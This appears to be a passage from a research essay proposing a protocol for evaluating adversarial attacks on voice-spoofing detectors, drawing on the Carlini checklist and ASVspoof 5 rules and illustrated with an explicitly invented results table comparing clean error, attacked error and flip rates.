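The attack budget should stay the same when the attack changes. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) describes a detector trained on alterations between 4 and 8 kHz. It also tests the detector against an adapted attack confined to frequencies below 4 kHz, where the training offered no direct protection. The defended detector's equal error rate was 0.5% without an attack, 3.8% under ordinary PGD and 7.9% under the adapted attack, while the undefended model's was 1.2%, 11.4% and 22.1%. The defended detector did much better than the undefended one under both attacks, but the adapted attack had a budget of 0.005 and the ordinary one 0.002. The larger budget could explain much of the increase in both models' error from ordinary PGD to the adapted attack.

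Reusing an attack prepared on the undefended model can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In the worst-case filter experiments, Malafide filters learned against the standard detector were tested on 12 configurations trained with filters. On all 12, they were less effective than filters learned directly against that configuration. On one configuration, the reused filters gave an EER of 3.4% and the direct filters 5.3%. On In-the-Wild, tripling the number of steps in the direct attack raised the defended detector's EER from 32.3% to 36.1%, so even a direct attack may understate the error that a more persistent attacker could cause.

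## An evaluation protocol for spoofing detectors

Carlini and colleagues wrote their 2019 checklist for researchers testing a defence, so most of its items guard against attacks that are too weak. Someone studying an attack on a spoofing detector must also avoid overstating the attack's strength. The checklist and the rules of the ASVspoof 5 challenge each cover a different part of that task.

### What existing guidance covers

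Carlini and colleagues count failing to report accuracy without an attack (clean accuracy) as a severe flaw, because a defence may reduce accuracy by more than its protection justifies, especially where attacks are rare. But they don't ask for clean accuracy on every test set, or on the same inputs as the attack. The 2024 study that attacked detectors on three datasets and gave clean results for only one would satisfy their requirement as written.

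They also recommend plotting the attack's success rate against its budget, up to the point where every attack succeeds. If the curve starts at a budget of zero and any error on an attacked input counts as a success, its first point is the clean error.

Random noise appears further down the list, with a suggestion to try at least 10,000 random changes per input. If random changes cause errors that the attack failed to find, the attack needs improving. A matched noise control instead shows how much damage an attacker could do without optimising anything. The same noise runs can serve both purposes if the evaluator saves every score.

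The sanity tests are also meant to expose weak attacks. A multi-step attack should beat a single-step one, a larger budget should never lower the success rate, and extreme distortion should reduce a classifier to guessing. A detector that already guesses on an unfamiliar dataset would pass the last test without being attacked. Carlini and colleagues call their items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy all of them.

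ASVspoof 5 provides rules for dividing the data. Wang and colleagues used different speakers in the training, development and evaluation sets, so a detector can't do well just by memorizing voices. The sets also contain different kinds of fake (eight, eight and 16, respectively), although some evaluation fakes are close variants of development ones. Only the evaluation set contains compressed speech, in 11 conditions, four of them at telephone bandwidth.

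The organisers also checked five properties unrelated to the voice that might give fakes away: peak volume, average energy, total length, and the length of the silence at each end. For each property, they calculated the EER of a detector using only that property. An EER near 50% means the property doesn't help to detect fakes. They then rescaled the volume, trimmed the ends and cut each recording to a random length, after which these properties had nearly the same distributions in real and fake speech. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they had removed the silence at the ends. According to the fuller description, they cut each end at a random point within the silence, so some may remain. The organisers left the training set untreated, so a detector can still learn these shortcuts from it.

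In the open part of the challenge, teams could use models pretrained on other speech only if that speech shared no speakers or recordings with the evaluation set. Wang and colleagues allowed models trained on LibriSpeech, whose speakers they had removed from the evaluation set, but not models trained on Libri-Light, which includes some of the evaluation speakers. Researchers who attack a detector using a dataset they describe as unfamiliar to it need to check the detector's pretraining data in the same way. The *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2025) bars participants in its voice-generation track from entering the spoofing-robust speaker verification track, presumably so that no team's system is tested on speech the team generated.

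Evaluators can sometimes measure the effect of an overlap they can't avoid. The generator behind the A17 fakes had trained on recordings of 12 evaluation speakers. The organisers found that speaker verification had an EER of 42.5% for those 12 and 44.7% for the rest, so the overlap hadn't made the fakes more convincing.

A spoofing challenge ranks detectors on recordings the organisers have already made. Researchers who study an attack still have to decide what the attacker knows, how strong the attack may be, which recordings to alter, what to compare them with and how to count a success. For example, ASVspoof 5 has no randomly filtered fakes to serve as a control, and the threshold behind its main metric depends on the test labels.

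Formal standards are of limited help so far. Work on an international standard for testing and reporting biometric deepfake detection began in May 2026, according to DIN's *Information technology*, a project page from the German standards institute. The "AWI" in its planned number, ISO/IEC AWI 26655, means that it is an approved work item, a stage before any published draft.

A European specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers injection attacks, in which a fraudster feeds data directly into a system instead of presenting it to a camera or microphone. According to iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, the specification's scope includes testing whether the system recognises legitimate users. This test provides a baseline for false rejection but can't measure how many ordinary fakes would pass without adversarial changes. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack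 Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that a commercial laboratory has begun testing products against the specification, and that an ISO/IEC standard on injection attacks should follow in 2027. A draft standard described in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* applies to voices as well as faces.

Readers need to know a test's scope to interpret its result. Biometric Update's *Veridas voice biometrics confirmed compliant with ISO PAD standard in iBeta test* describes a voice product that passed by blocking 100% of the attacks, which were voices played through a loudspeaker. The test didn't include synthetic voices, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the product detects them.

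### Nine steps

The order of the following steps matters because each one fixes something that an evaluator could otherwise adjust after seeing the results.

1. State the claim and the threat model. The claim might be that a filter makes a detector miss fakes it would otherwise catch. The threat model should say what the attacker knows, how many attempts they get, how much they may change and where they enter the system. ITU's *Telebiometric authentication using speaker recognition* (2026) identifies threats at four stages, from the presentation of speech to the final decision. The evaluator should also define a fake. ASVspoof 5 counts only generated or converted speech, so real speech rebuilt by a neural codec stays real. Writing all this down first prevents the claim from changing to fit the results.

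2. Fix the model and threshold on separate data. This includes any conversion of the scores. When Wang and colleagues converted each score y of the best open ASVspoof 5 entry to log(y/(1 − y)), its detection cost fell dramatically, although the model hadn't changed. Without this step, a badly placed threshold can look like the effect of an attack.

3. Measure clean performance for each dataset, generator and codec. Four of the top five open entries in ASVspoof 5 had EERs of 3% to 4% on a sample of that collection. On In-the-Wild, they ranged from 6.9% to 14.7%, and on ASVspoof 2019 from 16.3% to 26.6%. A baseline from one dataset or one detector therefore can't stand in for another. This step should use the full test sets, because 16 kinds of fake in 12 codec conditions make 192 combinations, and a sample of 400 fakes would have about two of each.

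4. Choose the recordings before attacking them. The evaluator should draw them at random from all the fakes and keep those that the detector already misses in the record. Otherwise, the sample may favour fakes on which the attack happens to work, and readers can't recover the clean error. Step 3 also shows how many recordings to draw. Estimating a flip rate near 50% to within five percentage points takes about 385 fakes that the detector catches without an attack. If it misses 45% of them, the evaluator needs about 700 in total.

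5. Run the processing-only controls on these recordings, and process the real speech in the same way. This separates damage done by the processing from damage done by the adversarial change.

6. Attack the same recordings. A different sample could differ in difficulty, and that difference would look like an effect of the attack. The evaluator should also check that the attack isn't too weak, for instance by doubling its number of steps to see whether more fakes pass. With an unlimited budget, every fake should pass, since the attacker could replace it with a real recording that the detector accepts.

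7. Report the clean error, the attacked error and the flip rate, with counts and intervals. A percentage without its denominator leaves readers guessing whether it includes fakes that passed before the attack.

8. Check speech quality and speaker match. These checks should cover the fakes that pass, before and after the attack, so that a recording too distorted to fool anyone doesn't count as a success. Automatic quality ratings can drift from one kind of recording to another, which is one reason why Wang and colleagues reported quality as an EER instead of an average rating.

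9. Release the scores for every recording, with its speaker, generator, codec and condition. Other researchers can then try different thresholds, pair the results and find mistakes in the tables. Carlini and colleagues also ask for code and trained models. Two of them had earlier re-examined a set of published defences with another researcher, and the three spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them. Releasing scores doesn't require releasing the attack. The ASVspoof 5 organisers published their database but share the protocols for generating its fakes only on request.

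### A completed report

The invented results below are for one detector, one threshold and one attack. The evaluator tested the detector on 400 fake and 400 real recordings from each of two collections, the detector's own and one other. Brackets contain 95% Wilson intervals.

| Measure | In-domain | Cross-dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Real speech rejected, no attack | 12 of 400, 3% (2–5%) | 20 of 400, 5% (3–8%) |
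| Fakes missed, no attack | 12 of 400, 3% (2–5%) | 180 of 400, 45% (40–50%) |
| Fakes missed, processing only | 20 of 400, 5% (3–8%) | 212 of 400, 53% (48–58%) |
| Fakes missed, attacked | 164 of 400, 41% (36–46%) | 236 of 400, 59% (54–64%) |
| Flip rate, processing only | 10 of 388, 3% (1–5%) | 44 of 220, 20% (15–26%) |
| Flip rate, attacked | 155 of 388, 40% (35–45%) | 66 of 220, 30% (24–36%) |
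| Errors corrected by the attack | 3 of 12 | 10 of 180 |
| Fakes passing detector and speaker verification, no attack | 11 of 400, 3% (2–5%) | 160 of 400, 40% (35–45%) |
| Fakes passing both, attacked | 100 of 400, 25% (21–29%) | 140 of 400, 35% (30–40%) |

On familiar data, the detector missed 12 fakes without the attack and 164 with it. The attack flipped 155 of the 388 fakes that the detector had caught, but it also led the detector to catch three of the 12 it had missed. Processing alone flipped only ten, so the adversarial change caused most of the new misses.

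On unfamiliar data, the detector missed 180 of 400 fakes before anyone altered them and 236 after the attack. The attack made it miss 66 of the 220 fakes it had originally caught. Processing alone raised the number of missed fakes from 180 to 212, so the adversarial change added a net 24, compared with 144 on familiar data. The strength of the evidence for those 24 depends on how many fakes changed in each direction between the processing-only run and the attack run, which the released scores would show.

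Error under attack is 18 points higher on unfamiliar data, but the flip rate is 10 points lower. The 95% interval for the difference in flip rates runs from about 2 to 18 points, so the attack probably flipped a smaller share there. A fair summary of the second column is: "The detector missed 45% of unfamiliar fakes without an attack and 59% with it, and the attack flipped 30% of those the detector had caught."

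### Whether the cause of a missed fake matters

One objection is that a bank loses the same money whatever the reason the detector missed a fake. This objection is largely right when the decision is whether to deploy the detector. A bank that receives calls like those in the second column, and expects every fake to be altered, should plan for 59% of the fakes to get past the detector. The 30% flip rate would badly understate its risk.

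Even so, the bank can't work out its risk from the attacked error alone. Attackers who can test recordings on the detector would use whichever version of each fake passes. In the cross-dataset test, 180 of the 400 fakes passed unaltered and another 66 passed only after the attack, so these attackers would get 246 through. If the bank also verifies the speaker, an attacker who has to choose one method for all the fakes would do better to leave them unaltered, because 160 unaltered fakes pass both checks and only 140 attacked ones do.

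The bank also needs to know how common attacks are. If fraudsters alter one fake in ten, the detector will miss about 46% of all fakes on the unfamiliar data and 7% on the familiar data. Both figures are much closer to the error without attacks than to the error under attack.

The cause of the missed fakes matters most when the bank wants to improve the detector. Suppose a defence made the detector completely resistant to the attack without changing its clean performance. It would still miss 45% of fakes in the unfamiliar data. Suppose instead that more varied training data reduced the clean error to 3%, and the attack still flipped 30% of the fakes caught. The detector would then miss 32% of fakes under attack. The newly caught fakes might be easier to flip, but the detector would still miss fewer fakes with the training data than with the defence unless the flip rate rose above 43%.

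The detector already catches 97% of unaltered fakes in the familiar data, so improving its performance on unaltered inputs could prevent few of its errors under attack. Making it completely resistant to attack would cut its error rate from 41% to 3%.
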